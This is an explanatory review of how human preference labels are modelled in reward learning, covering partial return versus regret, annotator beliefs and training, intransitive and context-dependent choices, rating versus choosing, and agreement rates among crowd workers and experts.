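Comparing partial return also causes problems when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal odds. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an annotator who compares partial return and never errs ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, so the labels don't indicate whether the agent should gamble. An annotator who compares regret prefers the gamble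 if the win is 11 and the safe option if it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

Random errors can make the partial-return model work here because how often they occur indicates the size of the gaps, as in the earlier argument for noisy teachers. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on errors an undesirable crutch, since it works only if the errors follow the assumed curve exactly.

Labels based on regret provably identify the best behaviour, given unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments. Segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank highest. These segments show which actions are optimal in each situation, and any reward that fits the labels must make the same actions optimal.

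The regret model's advantage is smaller with limited labels. On 100 random grids, each model learned from simulated labels that followed its own rule. With 30 labels, the regret model reached near-optimal driving on 83 grids and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91.

### What if annotators are wrong about the future?

The regret model assumes that annotators know V, the best total an agent could still achieve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when people have less expertise. They chose a game in which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is usually hard to find.

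Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that a learner can go badly wrong if it treats an annotator's false beliefs as correct. In their example, a robot has to reach treasure on a grid. One segment takes the robot left into a dead end at the edge, and another takes it closer to the treasure. An annotator who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around prefers the move to the left, expecting the robot to reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A learner that knows the true map and assumes the annotator compares segments by regret will conclude that the annotator values the left edge for its own sake.

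They propose that people compare the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the annotator's own estimate of the reward still to come. The learner then infers both the reward and the annotator's expectations from the labels. In the grid example, it can attribute the mistake to the annotator's expectations and still learn that the annotator wants the treasure. Similarly, the learner should treat a chess player's preference for capturing the queen as a belief about how to win, not as a separate goal.

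Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms, one of which implies that the annotator expects a segment to have no permanent effect on how the world develops. Their computer experiments were also successful, but they report no test against human labels. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same rule, in which choices depend on both realised and anticipated reward.

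The delivery data offer an indirect test. Bootstrapped return gives the starting position no weight, and regret gives it a weight of −1. The fitted weight of −0.53 is about halfway between them. When both segments start from the same place, the starting value cancels and this difference disappears. The remaining question is whose estimate of the future people use, which can't be tested with the delivery game because the researchers taught participants how it worked and excluded those who misunderstood.

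*SP3O* (2026) proposes another quantity between partial return and regret. To judge it, annotators need to predict only how the agent they are watching would continue, not how the best possible agent would. That seems more reasonable to expect of someone watching a short clip.

### Changing the annotators

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, since revised), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make annotators fit existing preference models. In five experiments, they taught people a game with known rewards and encouraged some of them to compare the quantity that a given model assumes, while a control group got no such encouragement. The table shows how often each model, assuming no noise, correctly predicted the labels of the control group and of the group steered towards that model.

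| Experiment | People per group | Partial return: control → steered | Regret: control → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed figures | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Changed question, game with chance | 10 | Not tested | 65.9% → 61.2% |

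In every control group that allows a comparison, regret predicted the labels better than partial return did. This supports the 2022 result and also means there was less room to steer people towards regret.

In this experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return while they compared the pairs. Another 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals used to calculate it. Nobody told either group to use these figures. Both groups' choices shifted strongly towards the quantity they were shown, and the partial-return and regret models each learned a better reward from the labels of the group shown that quantity than from the control group's.

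Part of the improvement may come from the choice of pairs. Pairs from a second round of data collection, in which one segment ended the game early, made up 46% of the partial-return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. In many of them, one segment has a delivery or a collision and the other has neither, a difference of about $50, so they are probably easier to judge. The method is also impractical for real annotation, because a developer who could display the true regret would already know the reward and would not need the labels.

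**Training.** Three groups of ten people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each labelled the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem with the mixture. One group learned to calculate a segment's "score so far" (its partial return). Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two segments from the same starting point exactly as regret does. The third was a control group. Both trained groups practised choosing by their quantity and received feedback, and their labels fitted the model based on that quantity significantly better than the control group's did.

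However, the researchers also asked the groups different questions. The control group chose the path they preferred, while the trained groups chose the path that scored higher on the measure they had learned. The experiment shows that people can estimate a quantity when taught it and asked for it, but not that training changed what they would compare if asked for a preference.

Better fit also did not guarantee a better reward. People trained on partial return gave labels that fitted the partial-return model well, but the reward learned from their labels was, if anything, worse than the one learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the segments being of equal length, because they had chosen these pairs largely at random. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one segment reached the destination early, the model learned good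 rewards more often from every group's labels. A developer who trains annotators to compare partial return therefore also has to choose the pairs carefully.

In practice, a developer would have to train people on one task and collect their labels on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on partial return or regret in the delivery game, then asked them for comparisons in a spaceship game with different rewards. The training on partial return carried over, but the training on regret had no detectable effect.

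The researchers blame fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to concentrate, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to work out their quantity, rating themselves 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial-return group. The second difference seems more important, since even the regret group found it fairly easy to concentrate. Another likely reason is that the control group was already choosing largely by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that training people's intuition about good decisions might work better than teaching them the calculation.

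The regret model learned better rewards from the trained group's labels in the new game, although those labels didn't fit the model any better. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to closer conformity, and it may reflect chance differences between two groups of ten people.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, and earlier evidence on framing gives some reason to expect it to matter. The researchers proposed wordings and voted on them. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage annotators to compare paths by partial return, they asked a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage comparison by regret, they asked a third group which path "reflects better decision-making". Each group had nine people.

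The question about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices significantly towards partial return, but much less than training did. Choices still depended on how much each segment improved the van's position. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. The rewards learned from answers to either reworded question were better than those learned from answers to the neutral one.

The final experiment separated regret from the change in expected return. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could have a bad result. They reused the question about decision-making and asked a third group which path they would "prefer to start with", to encourage them to consider where the van ended up.

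Neither question made people's labels fit its intended model significantly better. The share of labels that matched the change in expected return rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. The question about which path to start with made the labels fit regret significantly better, while the question designed for regret lowered that model's accuracy. So developers should test a new wording before relying on it, even if it seems to describe the right quantity.

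### Do people conform, or just understand the game better?

Any of these interventions might simply have taught people more about the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a better understanding would have made people's preferences fit every model better, not just the intended one, and that this did not happen in the experiments with displayed figures, training on the same game, and the first set of questions.

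In the game with chance, the labels from the "start with" question fitted both models best. The question may have made people think harder about the whole game, or this group may have happened to contain more careful people.

The exclusions make this harder to rule out. In the training experiment, the researchers removed and replaced 19 of 49 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. They removed 9 of 19 in both the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Perhaps the lessons on regret, which required people to work out the best possible score, also taught them the game. In the first question experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants. The results therefore describe people who understand the task well, who may reasonably represent trained annotators but not crowd workers in general.

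The significance tests also treat each label as a separate observation, but each group's labels, about 500 from ten people, are not independent. Two people who share an unusual habit can shift a fifth of their group's labels. The large effects of training on partial return would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis, because they appeared in two games with different participants, but the small effects of wording might not.

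All the tasks were small grids with a few clearly stated rewards, so a computer could calculate regret exactly. Real annotation tasks don't come with stated rewards, so someone comparing two clips of a robot tidying a kitchen would have to estimate both the rewards and the best possible outcome. Training may help much less when nobody can check those estimates.

### Does training distort what people report?

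Teaching people how to answer need not stop a developer from learning what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods try to change only how a person turns their underlying reward into a choice, not the reward itself. Someone who learns to report which van has earned more so far still values deliveries and coins exactly as before. A learning algorithm can interpret the label correctly if it is designed for the question the person was answering.

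This reply makes sense, but the experiments could not really test it. The researchers supplied the rewards, so participants had no values of their own for the training to distort. A better test would be to train two groups to compare different quantities on a task that people already care about, then check whether the learner recovers the same reward from both.

Partial return in particular seems to feel unnatural to people. The researchers asked participants in the training experiment how often they agreed that the path with the higher score, on the measure they had been taught, was the better one. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were apparently choosing paths that they did not consider better. This is harmless as long as everyone who uses the labels treats them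 as comparisons of partial return, but the labels will mislead anyone who later reuses them as a record of what people prefer.

The reply also assumes that an underlying reward exists before anyone asks about it. If people construct their preferences when answering, as Slovic argued, training may help to create the values it is supposed to leave unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system, and conclude that feedback reflects the interface as well as the person. Since no interface is neutral, this is a good reason to design one deliberately, but it also makes it harder to be confident that a particular design has left people's values unchanged.

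Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that labels based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner with both kinds of label would know more than a learner with only one, so in some cases it might be worth collecting both.

### Single answers and long tasks

For chatbot answers, the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears. Each segment is a single answer, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so their start values are equal and cancel. If the conversation ends there, both end values are zero. The two models then make identical predictions, so no experiment on such labels could distinguish them.

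In a longer conversation, an answer also affects what happens next. Suppose the assistant responds to the user with the wine stain by asking whether the stain has dried. The question is not much use in itself, but it may lead to better advice. An annotator who compares partial return will mark it down, while one who compares regret may prefer it to an immediate but generic answer.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the usual way of training chatbots makes more sense if annotators compare regret rather than immediate reward. Developers usually train the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer at each turn. If the score measures only immediate reward, this ignores the rest of the conversation. But if annotators compare regret, the learned score already includes each answer's effect on what follows,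 so choosing the highest-scoring answer is the right policy. The code is the same either way, which may help explain why RLHF works well even if the usual account of what people compare is wrong.

The distinction between partial return and regret also matters when annotators compare parts of a long task. For example, after an hour's work, one coding agent may have fixed four minor bugs, and another may have fixed none but found the design flaw that causes them all. The first has the higher partial return, while the second probably has the lower regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be particularly useful for training language models on tasks like this. But regret is much harder to judge here than in the delivery game, because the annotator has to know what an excellent agent would have done with the hour. Annotators may not know this, since, as Marklund and Van Roy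 point out, one reason for building AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't.

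## Do choices across several options follow from one utility scale?

Even with the right information about what annotators compare, a learner still has to put all the options on one scale. Because a scale orders the options, the hidden-utility model rules out stable cycles of preference. Suppose a third answer to the wine question, C, recommends salt. If an annotator reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the utilities would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Noise can produce an occasional cycle, but not one that persists over many repeats.

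The logistic rule also implies Luce's axiom: adding a third option does not change the odds between the other two. People can violate this axiom even when their preferences contain no cycles.

### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence for cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who published an experiment on simple gambles in 1969. Each gamble gave some chance of a prize and otherwise paid nothing. Here are three of the kind he used:

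| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| Y | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| Z | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

Someone might ignore a difference of 2 in 24 in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but take the better chance when the difference is larger. This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose answers leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between all ten pairs of five gambles, 20 times per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky reported that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

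Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's statistical test relied on the wrong distribution. With the right one, they found only one significant violation. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

### Variable but transitive preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had a cyclic preference. In their example, a student lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) two times in three, the library over the coffee shop (C) two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. It turns out that she always picks the place nearer to where she has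 just taught:

| Day | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Every day she has a perfectly good ranking, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a model in which people may change their ranking between choices, but each ranking is transitive. For any three options, this requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

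The adviser only just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the limit. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to 107 existing datasets, only 12 broke the inequalities and only four did so significantly, about what chance would produce. But each of those datasets pooled many people's choices. If half of a group had cyclic preferences in one direction and the other half in the opposite direction, every pair would split 50 to 50 and the group would pass the test.

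The defence also supports human rationality more than it supports the hidden-utility model. The adviser's preferences are transitive at every moment, but she has no fixed utilities for the three places. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of her choices on each pair would give all three places the same score and treat her as indifferent, although she has a firm preference every day. An annotator who cares most about accuracy in one session and about warmth in the next could cause the same error.

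### Do some people really have cycles?

Studies of individuals suggest that a minority of people make choices that don't follow from one utility scale. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four later experiments with equivalent gambles, covering 116 people in all. Among Tversky's eight participants, more accurate versions of the standard tests reject weak transitivity for three and mixtures of rankings for two. A Bayesian comparison, which also favours models that make narrower predictions, gives strong evidence against weak transitivity for six of the eight and against mixtures for three. In the four later experiments, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against weak transitivity for over a fifth of participants and against mixtures for about a quarter.

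The best-supported explanation for most of Tversky's intransitive participants is that they weighed the difference in chances of winning against the difference in prizes. On this account, they judged each gamble only by its advantages and disadvantages relative to the gamble it was compared with, so it had no value of its own. This contradicts the hidden-utility model much more directly than an adviser who changes classrooms does.

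Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, says that recent attempts failed, and includes the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues among them. Ranyard and colleagues say that several studies did replicate the pattern, and in an earlier paper they found that an intransitive model fitted four participants in the Regenwetter experiment. Both readings of that experiment are possible because weak transitivity also fitted every participant. The mixture test also has a weakness, which Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. It assumes that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, whereas the adviser keeps the same ranking all day.

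So some people probably have stable cycles, at least among gambles designed to produce them. Cycles could be much rarer among ordinary choices.

### Does random utility imply strong transitivity?

Some researchers test for a single scale using the stricter requirement of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied it to the choices of seven language models and stated that all random utility models satisfy it. This is true of the family they define, in which each option has a fixed score and independent noise with the same distribution, but not of random utility models in general.

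*Decision Forest* (Chen and Mišić, 2019) sets out the usual definition of a random utility model, in which each option has a random utility and these utilities can have any joint distribution. Such models are equivalent to probability distributions over rankings. The adviser's three equally likely rankings are therefore a random utility model, and they violate even weak transitivity.

Choices based on one utility scale can violate strong transitivity if some answers are noisier than others. Suppose that three answers have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with independent bell-curve noise. The first two are easy to judge, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the third is a joke that people find hard to judge, with a standard deviation of 3. People then choose the first over the second 92% of the time and the second over the joke 63% of the time, but the first over the joke only 74% of the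 time. Strong transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 92%. If annotators violated strong transitivity, a developer could therefore rule out a single scale with uniform noise, but not every model with a single scale.

### When a third option changes the odds

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, use a small example to show why Luce's axiom is implausible for text. A chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half cats. Asked to choose between "dog" and "cat", they split evenly. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers split evenly between two words for the same animal, so the shares should be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" over "cat" then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, whereas the logistic rule keeps them at 1:1 and gives each word a third.

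This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. It does no harm if annotators see only two answers at a time, because all three pairs split evenly and equal utilities fit them exactly. But it can reverse the order of the learned rewards when annotators pick the best of a longer list. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers to short ones, and each list has three informative answers and one short one. Each informative answer gets about 23% of the choices, while the short one gets 30%. A learner using the logistic rule would put the short answer 0.25 points ahead of each informative one. If the same annotators had compared pairs, it would have put the informative answer 0.85 points ahead.

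Xu and colleagues demonstrated this reversal with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They argue that people violate the axiom using examples of near-synonyms, not measurements of annotators. Their argument is still hard to dispute for answers that say almost the same thing.

The decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, is a more serious problem. Chen and Mišić describe an experiment by Dan Ariely in which 100 students chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*:

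| Subscription | Price | Choices with two options | Choices with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | $59 | 68 | 16 |
| Print only | $125 | Not available | 0 |
| Print and internet | $125 | 32 | 84 |

Nobody chose the print-only subscription, but offering it raised the share choosing print and internet from 32% to 84%. In any random utility model, adding an option can only lower the shares of the others or leave them unchanged. Changing moods and differences in taste therefore can't explain this increase, though they can explain the "cat" and "feline" example. Psychologists also report a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more appealing when a new one makes it the middle choice.

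An annotation form with four answers could easily contain a decoy, such as a slightly worse copy of another answer. There is very little direct evidence on whether a decoy changes what annotators choose.

### Models that allow context effects

In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) extend the logistic rule by making an option's utility the sum of effects from every other option in the set, each of which can raise or lower it. With ten options, the ordinary logistic model has nine free parameters and their full model has 89, though a compressed version needs fewer.

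The compressed model was fitted to surveys of travel around San Francisco, with 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 of how to get to and from a shopping center. A statistical test rejected Luce's axiom with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. On the 20% of choices held out for testing, the compressed model predicted better than both the ordinary logistic model and mixtures of several logistic models.

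The improvement may not be entirely due to context. The model treats thousands of travellers as one person, and travellers with different options probably differ in other ways. For example, someone without a car may live near a station because they like trains. An experiment that assigned the options at random would remove this problem.

Chen and Mišić represent shoppers as a mixture of decision trees, which check whether particular products are on offer. Across many product categories, their model predicted held-out sales better than both logistic models and a model based on mixtures of rankings. Since mixtures of rankings can represent any random utility model, this is some evidence that effects like the decoy effect matter outside the laboratory.

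Neither result applies directly to chatbot labels. Seshadri and colleagues also prove that choices from sets that are all the same size can't identify the parameters of their model. So a developer who collects only pairs can't learn from them how a third answer would change the choice.

### Cycles in annotators' labels

Tversky's explanation could plausibly apply to chatbot answers, which also differ in several ways at once. An annotator might pick the friendlier of two answers unless the other is much more accurate. With three answers, each slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the last, this could produce a stable cycle.

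There is hardly any direct evidence of how often annotators' choices across several options follow from one utility scale. Several papers on preference learning describe human feedback as cyclic, but the evidence they offer does not show cycles in annotators' own choices. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) cites Tversky's 1969 paper for cyclic patterns in human feedback. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on a "cyclic preference dataset" built by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so that one answer might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. Such a dataset can contain cycles even if no annotator's choices were cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large set of human preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases, but these figures are for language models acting as judges.

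*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) names three common sources of preference cycles: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators. The first two can occur within one person's choices. The third comes from pooling annotators and can occur even when each one is consistent.

Suppose three annotators rank the wine answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it produces the same percentages as the adviser.

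*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the paradox to show that the reward learned from a pool can depend on which pairs the developer collected. When all three pairs have the same number of labels, the three wine answers get equal scores. If the developer never collects labels comparing A with C, the learner scores A 1.39 points above C and predicts that 80% of choices between the two will favour A, when the true figure is 33%.

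It is less clear how common pooled cycles are. If every ranking of three answers is equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle settles at about 9% as the pool of annotators grows. It approaches one as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) says that it approaches one as the pool of annotators grows, which can't be right for a fixed, small set of answers. Real annotators agree far more than people with random rankings would, which makes cycles rarer.

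Measuring cycles within one person would require a design like Tversky's, in which the same annotator compares every pair from a set of at least three answers many times, with other items in between. With 20 repeats per pair, one set of three answers requires 60 judgements from each annotator.

### Rating an answer and choosing between two

If each answer has one utility, a person should give the higher score to the answer they would choose. Slovic's work on constructed preferences gives a reason to doubt this, and the best-known test on chatbot answers seems to confirm the doubt. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and direct choices between the same answers. They report that the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of the disagreements among human annotators involved ties:

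| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

Thirteen crowd workers gave scores and a different 13 made choices, so the experiment doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves. The researchers combined three people's labels for each verdict. Disagreement between the two groups would lower the match even if each person's own scores and choices agreed perfectly.

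That could account for most of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others doing the same task. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit given when only one side declared a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1%. Two combined verdicts should match somewhat better than one person's verdict and a combined one, so the change of task may still have had some effect, but the 60% figure greatly overstates it.

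A further comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers collected scores for two answers shown side by side and compared them with the scores for each answer alone. The verdicts differed on 58% of pairs, although both tasks used the same seven-point scale. Perhaps people judge answers differently when they see them together, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. A second group scoring the answers alone would have shown how much of the 58% was ordinary disagreement between raters.

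The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when scoring answers than when choosing between them, but its examples conflict. The summary says that annotators gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing. In an example in the main text, annotators chose an answer because it was dense, while raters gave it a lower score for being dense. Answers on which scores and choices disagreed were also closer in quality, as the hidden-utility model predicts.

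Human evaluations of trained systems give slight evidence of a real difference between scores and choices. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. When people compared the picked answers directly with another model's answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers individually, the model trained on choices gained about 4 points and the one trained on scores about 5. Sampling error could explain a good part of this reversal, but a developer who collects one kind of label should probably not evaluate the result with that kind alone.

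A better test would have the same people do both tasks. The evaluation of *Command A* (2025), Cohere's language model, comes close. Annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then stated which they preferred. However, someone who has just scored two answers 4 and 3 knows which choice would match those scores. To measure conflict between a person's scores and choices, the researchers would have to separate the two tasks by a few days. They would also have to repeat each task to measure how much a person's responses vary when the question stays the same.

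## How do experts and crowd workers differ as teachers?

In their HUB model, Freedman and colleagues give experts and crowd workers the same utilities and represent expertise as a single number, β, which is higher for experts. So for any pair of options, if experts choose A over B 90% of the time, crowd workers should choose A between 50% and 90% of the time. A large enough crowd would then nearly always pick the experts' preferred option by majority vote, and a developer would only have to compare the price of one expert label with the price of several crowd labels.

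Agreement within a group helps to show how noisy its members are, but not whether two groups are judging by the same criteria, because crowd workers can all agree on an answer that experts would reject.

### Agreement in early language-model studies

The best-known agreement rates come from three papers published between 2020 and 2022. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained freelancers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and gave them regular feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and a second group who hadn't taken it. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning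 from Human Feedback*, chose their main crowd workers by how well they wrote and didn't filter them by agreement.

Suppose that two annotators are equally noisy and all pairs are equally hard. Reversing the agreement formula given earlier, an agreement rate of a implies that each annotator picks the better option with probability

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2,

and β times the utility gap is then ln(p/(1 − p)). Chance agreement is 50% in every row:

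| Who agreed with whom | Material | Agreement | Each picks the better option | β × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with researchers (Bai) | About 320 pairs of chatbot answers | 63% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Annotators with each other (Stiennon) | Summaries, training data | 72% | 83% | 1.6 |
| Screened annotators with each other (Ouyang) | Answers to varied instructions | 72.6% | 84% | 1.6 |
| Researchers with each other (Stiennon) | Summaries from one model | 73% | 84% | 1.7 |
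| Annotators with researchers (Stiennon) | Summaries from one model | 77% | 87% | 1.9 |
| Unscreened annotators with each other (Ouyang) | Answers to varied instructions | 77.3% | 87% | 1.9 |

These conversions are fragile. If two people pick the better option with different probabilities, p and q, they agree at a rate of

1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If the researchers in Bai and colleagues' study never made a mistake, their crowd workers were right 63% of the time rather than 75%, and β times the utility gap was 0.5 rather than 1.1. Differences in difficulty between pairs matter just as much. People who are unanimous on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest also agree 63% of the time, and they pick the better option only 63% of the time on average.

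Comparisons vary widely in difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their preference models also did several points worse on them.

The agreement rates for the summaries give no sign that the researchers were less noisy than the freelancers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), which implies that each was right 84% of the time. They agreed with the freelancers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the formula for unequal annotators then implies that the freelancers were right 90% of the time. These margins of error are too wide to show that the freelancers were the better teachers, and the researchers had selected and trained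 the freelancers to agree with them.

Agreement rates can also mislead if readers overlook the chance level. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared their own choices of the best of four texts with those of their hired annotators, a task where chance agreement is 25%. They agreed 44% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 38% on summaries. If the three inferior texts were equally good, those rates correspond to about 72% and 67% on pairs, which is ordinary for this kind of work.

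### Specialists who judge AI output

Later studies asked specialists to judge work in their own fields. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work written by people or AI models, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the freelancers who compared Reddit summaries.

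Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) report a much lower agreement rate in *TASTE*. They asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 research proposals. Across 370 comparisons, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. Haste is unlikely to explain this, since each researcher had 90 minutes for 15 proposals.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion (68% on 65 comparisons). For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two items at least two points apart on a five-point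 scale. Agreement with other researchers on those comparisons was 77%.

Under the conversion above, the 53% agreement on the full set gives a β × gap of 0.5, and the 77% agreement on the selected pairs gives 1.9. The same ten people would therefore appear nearly four times as rational on the selected pairs, probably because those pairs have wider gaps.

Doctors agree about AI answers less than their raw agreement rate suggests. HealthBench, a medical benchmark (Arora et al., 2025), includes doctors' verdicts on whether chatbot answers meet particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases. The doctors therefore agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they also marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who ticked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree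 on 65% of cases, so the doctors' agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Many other medical and legal studies collect scores and report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. It is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if the raters agree perfectly. Averaging over a panel raises it. If a panel of k raters has a reliability of R, a single rater has a reliability of

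R / (k − (k − 1)R).

This adjustment changes the comparison between groups. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes its five specialists' ratings as highly reliable, but the figures are for the whole panel. *SteuerLLM* (2026), on German tax law, gives a figure for one rater, and *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes advice, gives both. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compares a panel of clinicians with a panel of laypeople. The formula supplies the missing figures in this table:

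| Raters | What they judged | Panel | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 specialists in Chinese medicine | Diagnoses and treatments | 0.75–0.94 | 0.37–0.76 |
| 3 evaluators with a tax-law background | 20 statements | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 6 senior diabetes clinicians, 3 per answer | Advice on 12 patients | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 5 clinicians | 90 medical answers | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 10 laypeople | The same 90 answers | 0.50 | 0.09 |

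Although the diabetes clinicians each had more than ten years of experience, a single clinician's score still mostly reflected noise or personal standards. Relative to the real differences between answers, one layperson's scores contained about twice as much noise as one clinician's. The panels in the last two rows look equally reliable only because there were twice as many laypeople as clinicians.

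β can represent this kind of difference. If both groups had rated the same quality, two lay ratings would be worth about one clinician's, and the choice between them would depend on price. But the clinicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated whether an answer was trustworthy, easy to understand and possible to act on.

### Do crowd workers want what experts want?

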